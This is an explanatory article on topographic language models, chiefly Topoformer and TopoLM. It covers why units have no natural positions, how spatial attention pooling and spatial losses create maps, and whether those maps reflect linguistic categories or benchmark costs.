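# Spatially organised language models: how units are given positions, and whether the resulting maps follow linguistic information

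## Why the units of a language model have no natural positions

In a spatially organised, or topographic, language model, the internal units have positions on a two-dimensional grid, and units close together respond to similar text. The units of an ordinary language model are in a list whose order is arbitrary, so a picture of their activity looks like television static. Several groups have now built models whose pictures show patches instead. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricted which units could interact, while *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) added a training penalty for neighbouring units that respond differently. Researchers hope that people will be able to read these pictures, and that the pictures will resemble the layout of the language areas in the human brain. It is less clear whether the patches follow linguistic information, and even less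 clear whether the models use them.

### From text to units

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of blocks, typically 12 to 96 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). In nearly all current language models, these are transformer blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's vector, such as the 17th number in the output of the fifth feed-forward layer. Its activity is the value of that number for a given token. People often call units neurons, but unlike neurons in a brain, they have no physical body or location.

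Attention moves information between tokens. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" needs something from the vector for "chicken". The attention layer computes three new vectors from each token: a query, which stands for what the token is looking for; a key, which other tokens' queries are compared against; and a value, which is what the token passes on. The match between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$:

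$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values. Most models run several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer hidden vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple function to each hidden number separately, and compresses the result back to the original length. Both layers add their output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, which passes to the next block.

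Language models learn their weights by predicting words. In next-word training, the model predicts each token from the text before it. In masked-word training, some tokens within a text are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. BERT, the best-known model of this type, selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of those with a blank marker (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). TopoLM learned by next-word prediction and the main Topoformer model by masked-word prediction, so they are awkward to compare directly.

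The order of the tokens matters, and the model receives explicit information about each token's position in the sentence, but the order of the units within a vector is arbitrary.

### Reordering four units

Take a feed-forward layer with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, four hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. The output adds up the four activities, each multiplied by its own output weight. For the input $(2, 1)$:

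| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Activity | Output weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | $x_2 - x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | $2x_2 + 1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 4. If we store the units in the order C, A, D, B and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the activities become (0, 1, 3, 2), the output weights become (2, 3, 1, −1), and the sum is 0 + 3 + 3 − 2, which is still 4. The two versions of the network give the same output for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. (If the outgoing weights stayed in their old order, the output would be 7.) But a two-by-two picture of the activities changes, from rows of 1, 2 and 0, 3 to rows of 0, 1 and 3, 2.

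*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same argument as a reordered sum for a layer of any width. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write it out for the transformer's feed-forward layer, which computes

$$\text{FF}(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. Replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$ leaves the layer's function unchanged. Since $\phi$ acts on each number separately, shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it, and $P^{\top}$ then undoes the shuffle. Four units can be ordered in 24 ways, and the number of ways to order the 2,048 hidden units of the original transformer has almost 5,900 digits.

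Training does not favour any of these orders. Every unit's starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the rule that updates them does not depend on the unit's number. All the orders are therefore equally probable, and the stored order carries no information about what the units do.

The argument also holds in real models. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, randomly renumbered the units in the residual streams of seven pretrained networks, changed the weights to match, and compared the raw output scores before and after. The largest difference was about 0.00013, and for BERT it was about 0.00002, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual units in GPT-2, which the mathematics does not guarantee will preserve the output, changed the scores by more than 100. Many newer models use a different normalisation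 step that makes sign flips harmless too, so a unit's sign is as arbitrary as its place. Sweeney also found that models fine-tuned from a common parent mostly keep the parent's numbering, so a unit's number can identify it across that family of models but still does not give it a position.

Other parts of the transformer allow more than reordering units. The score above depends only on the dot product of query and key, so a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible transformation that mixes the query units. Theus and colleagues show that any rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged once the scaling factors of the normalisation layers have been folded into the neighbouring weights, so the individual units there are an arbitrary choice of axes for describing the vector.

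Image networks are a partial exception. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that hidden neurons have no canonical order, but that shuffling the spatial positions inside a convolution filter (a small patch of weights that slides across the image) changes what the network computes. That geometry comes from the image, whereas a sentence provides only word order, which doesn't determine which units belong next to each other.

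### Maps in the cortex

Much of the brain's cortex does have a layout. Neurons there lie in a folded sheet, and neighbours often respond to similar things, an arrangement neuroscientists call topography. Rathi and colleagues list the standard examples from vision. Nearby points in the visual field activate nearby points in the early visual areas. In the first of these areas, neurons that prefer edges of a given orientation sit together, and the preferred orientation changes smoothly around central points to form "pinwheels". In later visual areas, patches of neurons respond mainly to faces or to scenes. Less is settled about language. Swindale and Goodhill (2022), in *Cortical Maps*, still counted it an open question whether Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with speech, contains ordered maps of speech-related properties.

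The usual explanation for cortical maps is wiring. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so if neurons with similar preferences need to exchange signals, placing them side by side saves both. According to *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space*, minimising wiring gives realistic orientation maps when the connections run between similarly tuned cells. If connections show no preference for similar cells, the same principle is compatible with a scattered, "salt-and-pepper" layout, as *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* explains. Mice have this layout and can still see, so cortical maps may save resources without contributing anything to the computation. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* similarly notes that, in its own model of cortex, any spatial arrangement that preserves the connections would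 process information identically. Swindale and Goodhill list whether maps have any real function among the field's unanswered questions.

In a language model, the weight between the 3rd and the 700th unit takes the same memory as the weight between the 3rd and the 4th, so nothing in ordinary training pushes similar units together. Anyone who wants a map has to add that pressure.

### From self-organising maps to topographic vision models

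Binhuraib and colleagues trace the idea to two older lines of work. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map (1982) starts with a grid on which every position holds a vector. For each input, the algorithm finds the position whose vector matches best and moves that vector and those of its neighbours on the grid a little towards the input. After many inputs, neighbouring positions hold similar vectors, and the grid forms a flat map of the data. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) instead gave positions to the units of networks that were learning a task and biased learning towards short connections, so the layout developed as the networks learned. All the later work reflects this difference between mapping what a network has already learned and shaping what it learns.

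The first topographic deep networks were models of vision. The topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN (Lee and colleagues, 2020), has a training objective that rewards nearby units for correlated responses. The interactive topographic network, or ITN (Blauch and colleagues, 2022), relies on constraints that depend on the distance between units. Both modelled the late visual areas, which contain face and scene patches, and confined the map to late layers. All-TNN (Lu and colleagues, 2023) and a newer TDANN made every layer topographic, and they reproduce pinwheels in early layers as well as category patches in late ones. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a Kohonen self-organising map to the representations of a vision network and obtained large-scale divisions by animacy and object size, along with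 face and scene regions. The network was trained without spatial pressure, which suggests that some of the structure in these maps is already present in a network's representations before its units are given positions. Deb, Deb and Murty (2024), in *TopoNets*, judged that earlier models trained on a task and a spatial objective together often lost task performance or predicted brain data less well.

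### What a readable layout offers, and what limits it

Binhuraib and colleagues describe spatial organisation as one way in which the brain is easier to interpret than a modern neural network. When a brain scan shows a patch that responds to faces, a researcher can look for the same patch in another person or study what happens when it is damaged. An equivalent picture for a language model would colour every unit by how much more it responds to, for instance, sentences about animals than sentences about tools. In an ordinary model, the coloured units are scattered among the rest. A statistical test will find them, but a person looking at the picture learns little beyond how many units passed the test. If the units lay in patches, the same person could see how large each patch was and whether it overlapped with the patch for some other property. This would save considerable effort in a model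 with thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers.

The main obstacle is that many units respond to several unrelated things, a property that interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a unit might be active for plural nouns, dates and fragments of computer code. It has only one position on the grid, so whether it is placed among the units for plurals or the units for dates, the map misrepresents its other responses. A map that contrasts plural with singular sentences would highlight this unit, and a reader might label the area "grammatical number" without learning that the unit also responds to dates. Drawing more maps helps, but only for properties that somebody thought to test.

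There is also a reason to expect individual units to respond to mixtures of unrelated features. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as organised around features that are directions. A direction is a particular combination of many units' activities, and it lines up with a single unit only in a special case. Because the residual stream can be rotated freely, features don't have to line up with units. A property that the model represents well can then appear on the sheet as a weak response everywhere. Spatial training does not obviously fix this, because it rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, and neighbours that respond to the same mixture of unrelated features fully satisfy that objective.

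### Three claims to keep apart

A picture with clear patches invites at least three conclusions:

- Neighbouring units respond alike.
- The patches correspond to linguistic categories, such as nouns against verbs or grammatical against ungrammatical sentences.
- The model relies on the patches to do its work.

Similarity between neighbouring units is the easiest property of a map to establish and the least informative, because the spatial constraint produces it directly. Measuring it mostly checks that training worked. Blurring any model's activity over adjacent grid positions also raises it, even when the positions are random.

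Testing whether a map corresponds to linguistic categories requires sentences that differ in the property being tested and, ideally, in nothing else. Otherwise a patch that seems to respond to animacy may be responding to sentence length or rare words. The test also requires a control model trained in the same way but without the spatial constraint. If the control distinguishes the two kinds of sentence equally well with scattered units, the spatial model has rearranged the information without gaining any.

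Reliance is the hardest to show, and the reordering argument limits what it could mean. Shuffling the units of a trained topographic model, along with all their weights and connections, removes the patches from the map but leaves the output unchanged. The model therefore cannot depend on where its units sit, though it can depend on the particular units that make up a patch. Researchers can test this by switching those units off and comparing the damage with that caused by switching off an equal number elsewhere.

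## Making attention local: the Topoformer

Binhuraib and colleagues presented the Topoformer at a workshop in 2024, some months before TopoLM appeared, and posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025. Their method changes two steps inside the attention layer so that they connect units that lie close together on a sheet. Spatial querying organises the queries and keys, and spatial reweighting organises the values and the layer's output. The method leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged and adds nothing to the training objective, so the model still learns only by doing its task.

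### Spatial querying

The dot product in ordinary attention pairs off query and key units by number, so the fifth query unit never meets the sixth key unit. Spatial querying lets each key unit meet a whole neighbourhood of query units. If the rows of $Q$ hold the tokens' queries and the rows of $K$ hold their keys, the ordinary scores are $QK^{\top}$ and the Topoformer's scores are

$$QMK^{\top},$$

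scaled by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as before. $M$ is a fixed table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for every unit. Each column belongs to one key unit and has a one for every query unit within a circle around that key unit's position. The model sums the query units in the circle and multiplies the sum by the key unit. A width setting determines how much of the sheet the circle covers. Every query unit in the pool counts equally, and training leaves $M$ alone, though Binhuraib and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn the weights within each pool.

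Their worked example has three units and this pooling matrix:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns show that the first key unit is multiplied by $q_1+q_2$, the second by $q_2+q_3$, and the third by $q_1+q_3$. Suppose one token's query is $(1, 2, 0)$ and another token's key is $(3, 1, 2)$. The ordinary score is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. With the queries pooled, the three sums are 3, 2 and 1, and the score is 9 + 2 + 2 = 13. Pooling the keys instead gives the same score. The first query unit is then multiplied by $k_1+k_3=5$, the second by $k_1+k_2=4$, and the third by $k_2+k_3=3$, which gives 5 + 8 + 0 = 13.

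The paper says that this pooling biases queries towards local smoothness, and the same numbers suggest why. During training, the correction to each unit depends on how much a small change in that unit would change the score. A small increase in $q_1$ changes the score by $k_1+k_3$ times as much, and a small increase in $q_2$ changes it by $k_1+k_2$ times as much. Both quantities contain $k_1$, so the two units receive partly the same correction. On a large sheet, the circles around adjacent positions overlap almost completely, and adjacent query units receive nearly the same correction every time. The same holds for adjacent key units, whose corrections depend on overlapping sums of queries. Neighbours start out with unrelated random weights, but most of what they learn afterwards is shared. (The Topoformer's training algorithm, Adam, also rescales the correction to each weight separately,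 so this account is approximate.)

### What pooling does and does not rule out

A short argument, which Binhuraib and colleagues do not make, shows that pooling does not necessarily create the map by stopping the model from using scattered units. Let $X$ hold the token vectors entering the layer, so that $Q=XW_Q$ and $K=XW_K$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned weights. The scores are then $XW_Q\,M\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top}$.

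The product $W_QM$ is a matrix of query weights, so an ordinary single head can compute every attention pattern that a Topoformer can. After training, one could multiply $M$ into the query weights and run the result as standard attention with no extra computation.

The converse holds whenever $M$ has an inverse. Take any ordinary head with query weights $W_Q$, and give the Topoformer the weights $W_QM^{-1}$ instead. The pooling then cancels:

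$$(W_QM^{-1})\,M\,W_K^{\top}=W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

The three-unit matrix has determinant 2, so it is invertible. The model can recover the ordinary score of 5 by supplying the query $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac32, \tfrac12)$, whose pools sum to 1, 2 and 0, the original three numbers. With an invertible $M$, the model can therefore compute any standard attention pattern, including patterns in which neighbouring units do unrelated things. Since the constraint does not limit what the model can express, the topography has to come from how training proceeds.

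Some pooling matrices have no inverse. If four units form a ring and each pool contains a unit and the next one along, the query $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ sums to zero in every pool, and no choice of weights can recover it. The paper does not report whether the matrices in the trained models are invertible. Even if $M$ is invertible, a pattern that flips between neighbours nearly cancels inside a large pool. The model would need large opposing weights to use such a pattern, and training that starts from small random weights is unlikely to find them. A large pool can therefore restrict the model in practice, and a smooth map may be the arrangement that was easiest for training to reach.

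### Spatial reweighting and the single head

After adding up the weighted values, the attention layer multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W^O$. In a standard transformer this matrix connects every output unit to every value unit. The Topoformer keeps only the connections within a circle around each output unit. The width of this circle has its own setting, and unlike the ones in $M$, the remaining weights are learned. With both changes in place, the layer computes

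$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W^O_{\text{local}}.$$

In preliminary experiments, Binhuraib and colleagues found that local connections produced a full map only when the weights were large and positive, so they multiply the usual random starting weights by ten and drop the minus signs. The signs matter because they affect whether neighbouring units behave alike. If two neighbouring output units both draw on value units $a$ and $b$ and all the weights are positive, both outputs resemble $a+b$. With random signs, one unit might compute $a-b$ and the other $b-a$, which are exact opposites. Binhuraib and colleagues liken the positive weights to the excitatory connections that dominate communication between areas of the cortex.

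It is not entirely clear whether the weights stay positive. *Brain-like functional organization in Topographic Transformer models of language processing* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024), a short conference paper on the same model, describes them as "strictly positive". The longer paper describes them only as starting positive, in which case training could push some below zero.

A version of the cancelling argument also applies here. Each output unit could depend almost entirely on the value unit at its own position, while the value weights, which are still fully connected, do all the mixing. Local output connections therefore need not limit what a layer with one attention head can compute.

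The two devices differ in whether similarity between neighbours has to be learned. The query and key maps show activity before pooling, so if neighbours respond alike there, the similarity comes from training. The output maps show activity after the local sums. Two adjacent output units add up nearly the same value units with positive weights, so they would respond alike even in an untrained model with random values. Some smoothness in the output maps is therefore built in, and a fair test of what training contributes would compare them with the output maps of an untrained Topoformer.

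Both devices apply within a single head. In a model with several heads, spatial querying could organise the units inside each head, but nothing would determine how the heads' maps should be arranged relative to one another. Binhuraib and colleagues therefore use one head per layer. They keep the output matrix, which multi-head models normally need for combining heads, because spatial reweighting acts on it. The drawback of using one head is that each layer has only one set of attention weights to control what a token takes from the others.

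Even with one head, a layer has four maps (query, key, value and output) rather than one common map, so a 16-layer Topoformer has 64. Spatial querying ties the query map to the key map, and spatial reweighting ties the value map to the output map, but nothing in the equation ties the first pair to the second. A patch in the upper left of the key map has no particular relation to the upper left of the value map, or to the same corner in the next layer.

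### A one-layer model of film reviews

The first trial used a single-layer model with 400 units arranged on a 20-by-20 sheet. It learned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary one-layer transformer reached an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.81 with spatial querying and 0.75 with both devices.

Accuracy fell from 0.81 with spatial querying alone to 0.75 with spatial reweighting added, but the two models also differed in pool width and training batch size. The model with querying alone used a pool width of 0.3. The model with both used 0.1 for each and needed a larger batch because its training was less stable. Narrower query pools generally improved accuracy, so reweighting may have lowered it by more than six points. Each accuracy is a single figure with no range, so the two-point gap between 0.83 and 0.81 is hard to interpret.

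The maps appeared where the design predicts. With spatial querying alone, only the queries and keys were organised. When Binhuraib and colleagues coloured each unit by its preference for positive or negative reviews, units with the same preference clustered in those two sublayers but were scattered in the values and outputs. They also looked for structure without choosing a contrast in advance, using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of shared variation that explain most of the differences in a set of responses. The two strongest patterns varied smoothly across the queries and keys, and the second aligned with the sentiment map. Adding spatial reweighting produced visible organisation in the values and outputs as well.

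This case is about as favourable as possible, because the model had been trained on the same distinction that the map displays. It shows that each device organises the sublayers it acts on, but not what a map would look like in a model trained on general text.

The authors then trained the model with both devices across a range of pool sizes. Accuracy fell as the query pools grew. Query pool size accounted for 86% of the variation, and the size of the reweighting neighbourhood for about 1%. They attribute this to large pools averaging away information in the queries, whereas the output weights are learned and don't have to average anything. This fits the near-cancellation described above.

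Within the range the authors tried, smaller query pools gave better accuracy and better-organised keys, and they chose their settings accordingly. The largest pools gave poor accuracy and hardly any organisation. The trend can't continue down to a pool of one unit, because that is ordinary attention and produces no map. The size of the reweighting neighbourhood made little difference to the maps, and the outputs were organised across a large range of sizes.

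### The 16-layer model and its test scores

The larger model, Topoformer-BERT, has 16 layers and was trained for 12 hours to predict masked words in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles. The recipe came from *Cramming* (2022), in which Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein tested how good a BERT-style model they could train in one day on a single graphics processor. As a control, Binhuraib and colleagues trained a single-head BERT on the same data in the same way, but without either spatial device.

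They compared the models on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which each model is trained further (fine-tuned). The average score counts MNLI twice because that task has two test sets.

| Task | What the model must judge | Multi-head BERT | Single-head control | Topoformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 83.0 / 83.2 | 81.1 / 81.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
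| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 91.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 84.8 | 82.1 | 75.1 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 54.7 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 88.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 86.4 | 84.8 | 81.5 |
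| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 43.7 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Average | | 78.1 | 76.9 | 75.3 |

Binhuraib and colleagues conclude that the Topoformer performs "on par" with the non-topographic control. The averages differ by only 1.6 points, but the Topoformer scored lower on six of the eight tasks, tied on one and scored higher on one. The tie, on RTE, is not very informative because both models scored close to chance.

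The drop in scores is also uneven across tasks. STS-B fell by 7 points and accounts for almost half of the gap in the average; without it, the gap would be about 1 point. The next largest drop was 3.3 points on MRPC, which also requires the model to compare the meanings of two sentences. QQP is a similar task but fell by only 0.7 points, perhaps partly because it has more fine-tuning data. Geiping and Goldstein observed that fine-tuning on the larger tasks, including QQP, can smooth out differences between a fully trained BERT and their versions trained with less compute. If that also applies here, the smaller tasks better show how the spatial constraints affected the model before fine-tuning, and the GLUE average understates the effect. The Topoformer paper does not explain the drop on STS-B.

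The Topoformer's loss of 1.6 points is comparable to the gains from deliberate improvements to this recipe. Geiping and Goldstein attribute a gain of about two points to all their changes to BERT's architecture combined, and about one point to their better training data.

Part of the gap may also be chance. Binhuraib and colleagues report one pretraining run per model, and models trained identically from different random starting weights differ. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which presents a set of such repeated runs for BERT, found a statistically significant difference between two of them on a measure of gender bias. That measure is unlike a GLUE average, so we can't use it to estimate how large the chance variation would be here. Several runs of the Topoformer and its control would show how much of the gap is chance. Until then, the scores support describing the Topoformer as slightly worse,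 and clearly worse on sentence similarity in the one run available, more than they support calling it "on par".

The multi-head column needs more caution because all of its scores match, to the last printed digit, those that Geiping and Goldstein reported for their own model after a day of training on an A4000 graphics processor. Binhuraib and colleagues probably copied the scores from that paper. If so, the multi-head model was trained for twice as long as the single-head control and on different data, so the 1.2-point gap between them can't be attributed to using one head. When Geiping and Goldstein trained a multi-head model on the original books-and-Wikipedia data, using a different processor, it averaged 77.3, only 0.4 above the single-head control. Restricting the model to one head may therefore lower its scores only slightly, at least at this scale.

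### Which sublayers are organised

Binhuraib and colleagues recorded the large model's responses to 300 random sentences from the training collection and computed a topography statistic, which is higher when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. The statistic was highest for the queries and keys, lower for the attention outputs and lowest for the values, but it was above zero for all four in every layer. Most of the effect was local, with similarity falling off over short distances, as expected when only nearby units are connected. The single-head control showed no comparable organisation in any sublayer.

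The ranking makes sense given how the devices work. $M$ never changes, so it pushes neighbouring queries and keys towards each other throughout training. The output weights start out positive but can then diverge, which weakens the pressure on neighbouring values to be similar. The outputs are smoother partly because they are local sums. The clearest maps, in the keys and queries, are therefore also the ones in which the smoothness is learned. This makes the keys of the final layer a reasonable choice for the later test for linguistic categories.

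Deb and colleagues, who developed a competing method, judged that the Topoformer had only modest topography in its output space. They reported that most of their own language models were smoother than even the Topoformer's queries, keys and values. However, they describe the Topoformer in that comparison as a BERT trained on IMDB, while the 16-layer model was trained on books and Wikipedia, so their figure may come from the small film-review model.

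Rathi and colleagues, whose team includes Binhuraib and Blauch, tested the 16-layer model alongside TopoLM. They caution that it is "a *baseline*, but not a control", because it differs from TopoLM in its training data, number of heads and use of words on both sides of a gap. They suggest that organising only the attention layers may put the model at a disadvantage on some contrasts, because attention mainly captures relations between tokens and some test items were only one or two words long. On those items, which contrasted nouns with verbs, the Topoformer's maps were very smooth, but few or none of its units responded more strongly to either category by a statistically significant margin.

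## Training with a penalty on unlike neighbours: TopoLM

TopoLM keeps all the connections of an ordinary transformer but changes the training objective. Rathi and colleagues gave each unit a fixed position on a sheet and added a penalty that grows when nearby units respond less alike than distant ones. In EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory behind the model, described this as "adding a rule" that encourages spatial smoothness.

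The model follows the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 transformer blocks and 16 attention heads per block. Rathi and colleagues increased the vector length from 768 numbers to 784 so that each vector fills a 28 by 28 grid. Every attention layer and every feed-forward layer has a sheet for its output, which makes 24 sheets. The penalty applies to each output before it is added to the residual stream. Neither the residual stream nor the longer hidden vector inside each feed-forward layer has a sheet.

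TopoLM gives its units random positions before training and keeps them fixed. The newer TDANN, the vision model that inspired it, needed more preparation. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a network without any spatial term, then swapped its units around until neighbours responded alike to striped images. They froze those positions and trained again from random weights. This was necessary because units in a convolutional network share weights, so changing one unit to match its neighbours also changes many units elsewhere. Each output unit in a transformer layer has its own weights, which may be why random positions are enough for TopoLM. Because the positions are random, the placement of the units adds no information about language to the map.

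### How the spatial loss works

For every pair of units, the spatial loss compares two numbers. One is the correlation between the units' activities across a batch of text, which is 1 if they rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. The other is the inverse of the distance between them, which is large for close pairs and small for distant ones. If $\mathbf{r}_k$ lists the response correlations for all pairs in layer $k$ and $\mathbf{d}_k$ lists their inverse distances, the loss for that layer is

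$$SL_k=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\text{corr}(\mathbf{r}_k,\mathbf{d}_k)\bigr).$$

The outer correlation is high when the pairs that lie close together also respond alike, and the loss is then near 0. The loss is 0.5 if position and similarity are unrelated, and 1 if close pairs are consistently the least alike.

Distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two units, so a diagonal neighbour is at distance 1, like a neighbour in the same row. In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) write the inverse distance as $1/(1+\text{distance})$. It drops from 0.50 to 0.33 between distances 1 and 2, but only from 0.100 to 0.091 between distances 9 and 10. The loss therefore depends mostly on close neighbours.

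Take three units, A, B and C, whose responses have correlations of 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C. If they stand in a line in the order A–B–C, the inverse distances for the same pairs are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The response correlations differ from their mean by 0.267, 0.167 and −0.433, and the inverse distances differ from theirs by 0.056, 0.056 and −0.111. The correlation between the two lists is

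$$\frac{0.267(0.056)+0.167(0.056)+0.433(0.111)}{\sqrt{0.287\times0.0185}}\approx0.991,$$

and the loss is half of 1 − 0.991, or about 0.004. Three units can stand in a line in six orders, but mirror images have the same distances, which leaves three cases:

| Order in the line | Inverse distances (AB, BC, AC) | Correlation with responses | Spatial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B–C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
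| B–A–C | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | −0.38 | 0.69 |
| A–C–B | 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 | −0.61 | 0.80 |

The worst order puts C, which has little in common with A, between the two units that are most alike.

Units in TopoLM have fixed positions, so training has to change their responses. If the three units are fixed in the order A–C–B, the penalty pushes the weights to make C respond like both of its neighbours and A and B respond less like each other. Once the correlations reach 0.8 for A and C, 0.7 for C and B, and 0.1 for A and B, the loss is back to 0.004.

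### Relative and absolute similarity

The outer correlation does not depend on the overall level of similarity. Response correlations of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.91 in the order A–B–C and correlations of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.01 would both give the same loss of 0.004, although the three units are near-copies of each other in the first case and almost unrelated in the second. A low spatial loss means that similarity falls with distance in the right pattern, but not necessarily that neighbours are very similar.

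The penalty is deliberately loose because a stricter one caused problems in an earlier version of the TDANN. That version penalised the absolute gap between each response correlation and the inverse distance. On a small sheet, where all distances are short, every inverse distance is close to 1, so the penalty pushed all units to respond almost identically. If the three units above were spaced 0.1 apart, the inverse distance for A and C would be 0.83, and the penalty would push their correlation up from 0.1 towards that value. Margalit and colleagues found that layers with short distances could keep this penalty low only with "pathologically high" correlations. They replaced it with the relative version, which TopoLM uses with an added factor of one half.

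They also measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns that account for a layer's activity, in a late layer of each version. It was 27.8 without a spatial loss, 13.2 with the relative loss and 6.5 with the absolute loss, so even the gentler penalty roughly halved the variety of responses. Some reduction is expected, because a unit that behaves like its neighbours adds little to what they already provide.

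### From the loss to a trained model

The full objective adds the spatial losses of all layers to the ordinary next-word loss, $TL$:

$$\ell=TL+\sum_k\alpha_k\,SL_k,\qquad \alpha_k=2.5.$$

A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so Rathi and colleagues estimate the loss from samples. For each batch of text, they pick five random neighbourhoods on every sheet, each extending five positions in every direction from its centre, and average the results. A complete neighbourhood holds 121 units and 7,260 pairs, and the loss never includes a pair more than ten rows or columns apart. They chose the number and size of the neighbourhoods by trial, but report that neither had much effect on task performance or on how organised the maps were.

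The weight of 2.5 mattered more. Maps did not form properly at lower weights, and higher weights harmed both task performance and "the development of meaningful representations". Margalit and colleagues saw the same pattern in vision, where maps were absent at a weight of zero, well structured at intermediate weights and degraded at high ones. They chose their weight, 0.25, by comparing the maps with measurements from monkey and human brains. Rathi and colleagues mention an extensive search but do not say how they judged whether representations were meaningful. If they looked at noun and verb clusters while choosing the weight, the clusters they later report would be weaker evidence.

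TopoLM was trained on text from a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The control model had the same architecture, data and settings, except that the spatial weight was set to zero. Training took five days on four A100 graphics processors, and each run stopped after the next-word loss on held-out text rose three times in a row.

At the end of training, TopoLM's spatial losses added up to 0.108, or about 0.0045 for each of the 24 sheets, which is almost the same as the loss for the best order in the example. With random positions, each sheet's loss would start near 0.5, so the weighted spatial term would start at about 30. By comparison, a model guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens has a next-word loss of about 11. By the end, the spatial term contributes 0.27 to the objective and the next-word loss about 3.1. The size of a term is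 only a rough guide to how strongly it affects the weights, but these figures suggest that the spatial term has the most influence early in training and that the finished model satisfies it almost completely.

### What the loss does not determine

The loss uses only the units' activity on ordinary web text and has no term for nouns, verbs, grammar or meaning, so any patch that corresponds to a linguistic category is a finding about the trained model. The maps' smoothness is not a finding in the same sense, because the topography statistic measures nearly the same relation as the loss.

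The loss also doesn't specify which aspects of the text should make two units count as alike. The correlation is computed over everything in the batch, so differences that appear in almost every sentence, such as common against rare words, can influence it far more than rare ones. If two neighbouring units responded alike to nearly all text and differently only to an unusual grammatical construction, that difference would hardly affect the penalty. A map could therefore be very smooth while the units that distinguish that construction are scattered across it.

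Directions on the sheet have no meaning either. Rotating a square grid by a quarter turn or reflecting it changes no distances, so eight versions of every map have the same loss. A patch of noun-preferring units in the upper left of one model could appear in the lower right of an identically trained one. Only relations between neighbours can be meaningful, such as whether the noun patch borders the patch for concrete words. Comparing or averaging maps from several training runs therefore requires aligning them first.

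The loss compares only units that are at most ten positions apart, so it does not constrain how units are arranged over longer distances. One large noun patch and two small ones in opposite corners can score equally well. The objective therefore does not fix the number of patches for a category, and that number could easily vary between runs.

However, the loss does depend on the sign of a unit's activity, which is slightly odd. Two units with exactly opposite activity carry the same information, since one is the other multiplied by −1, yet the loss treats them as completely unlike. Training will tend to separate such a pair or flip the sign of one. Flipping every unit on the sheet together changes no correlation, so the loss doesn't determine whether a patch signals nouns by high or low activity.

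### Why every layer has its own shuffle

Rathi and colleagues shuffle the unit positions separately for each layer, so unit 17 might be near the centre of the sheet for one layer's output and in a corner for the next. This is meant to stop the model from satisfying the spatial penalty in one layer and copying the same arrangement to the others.

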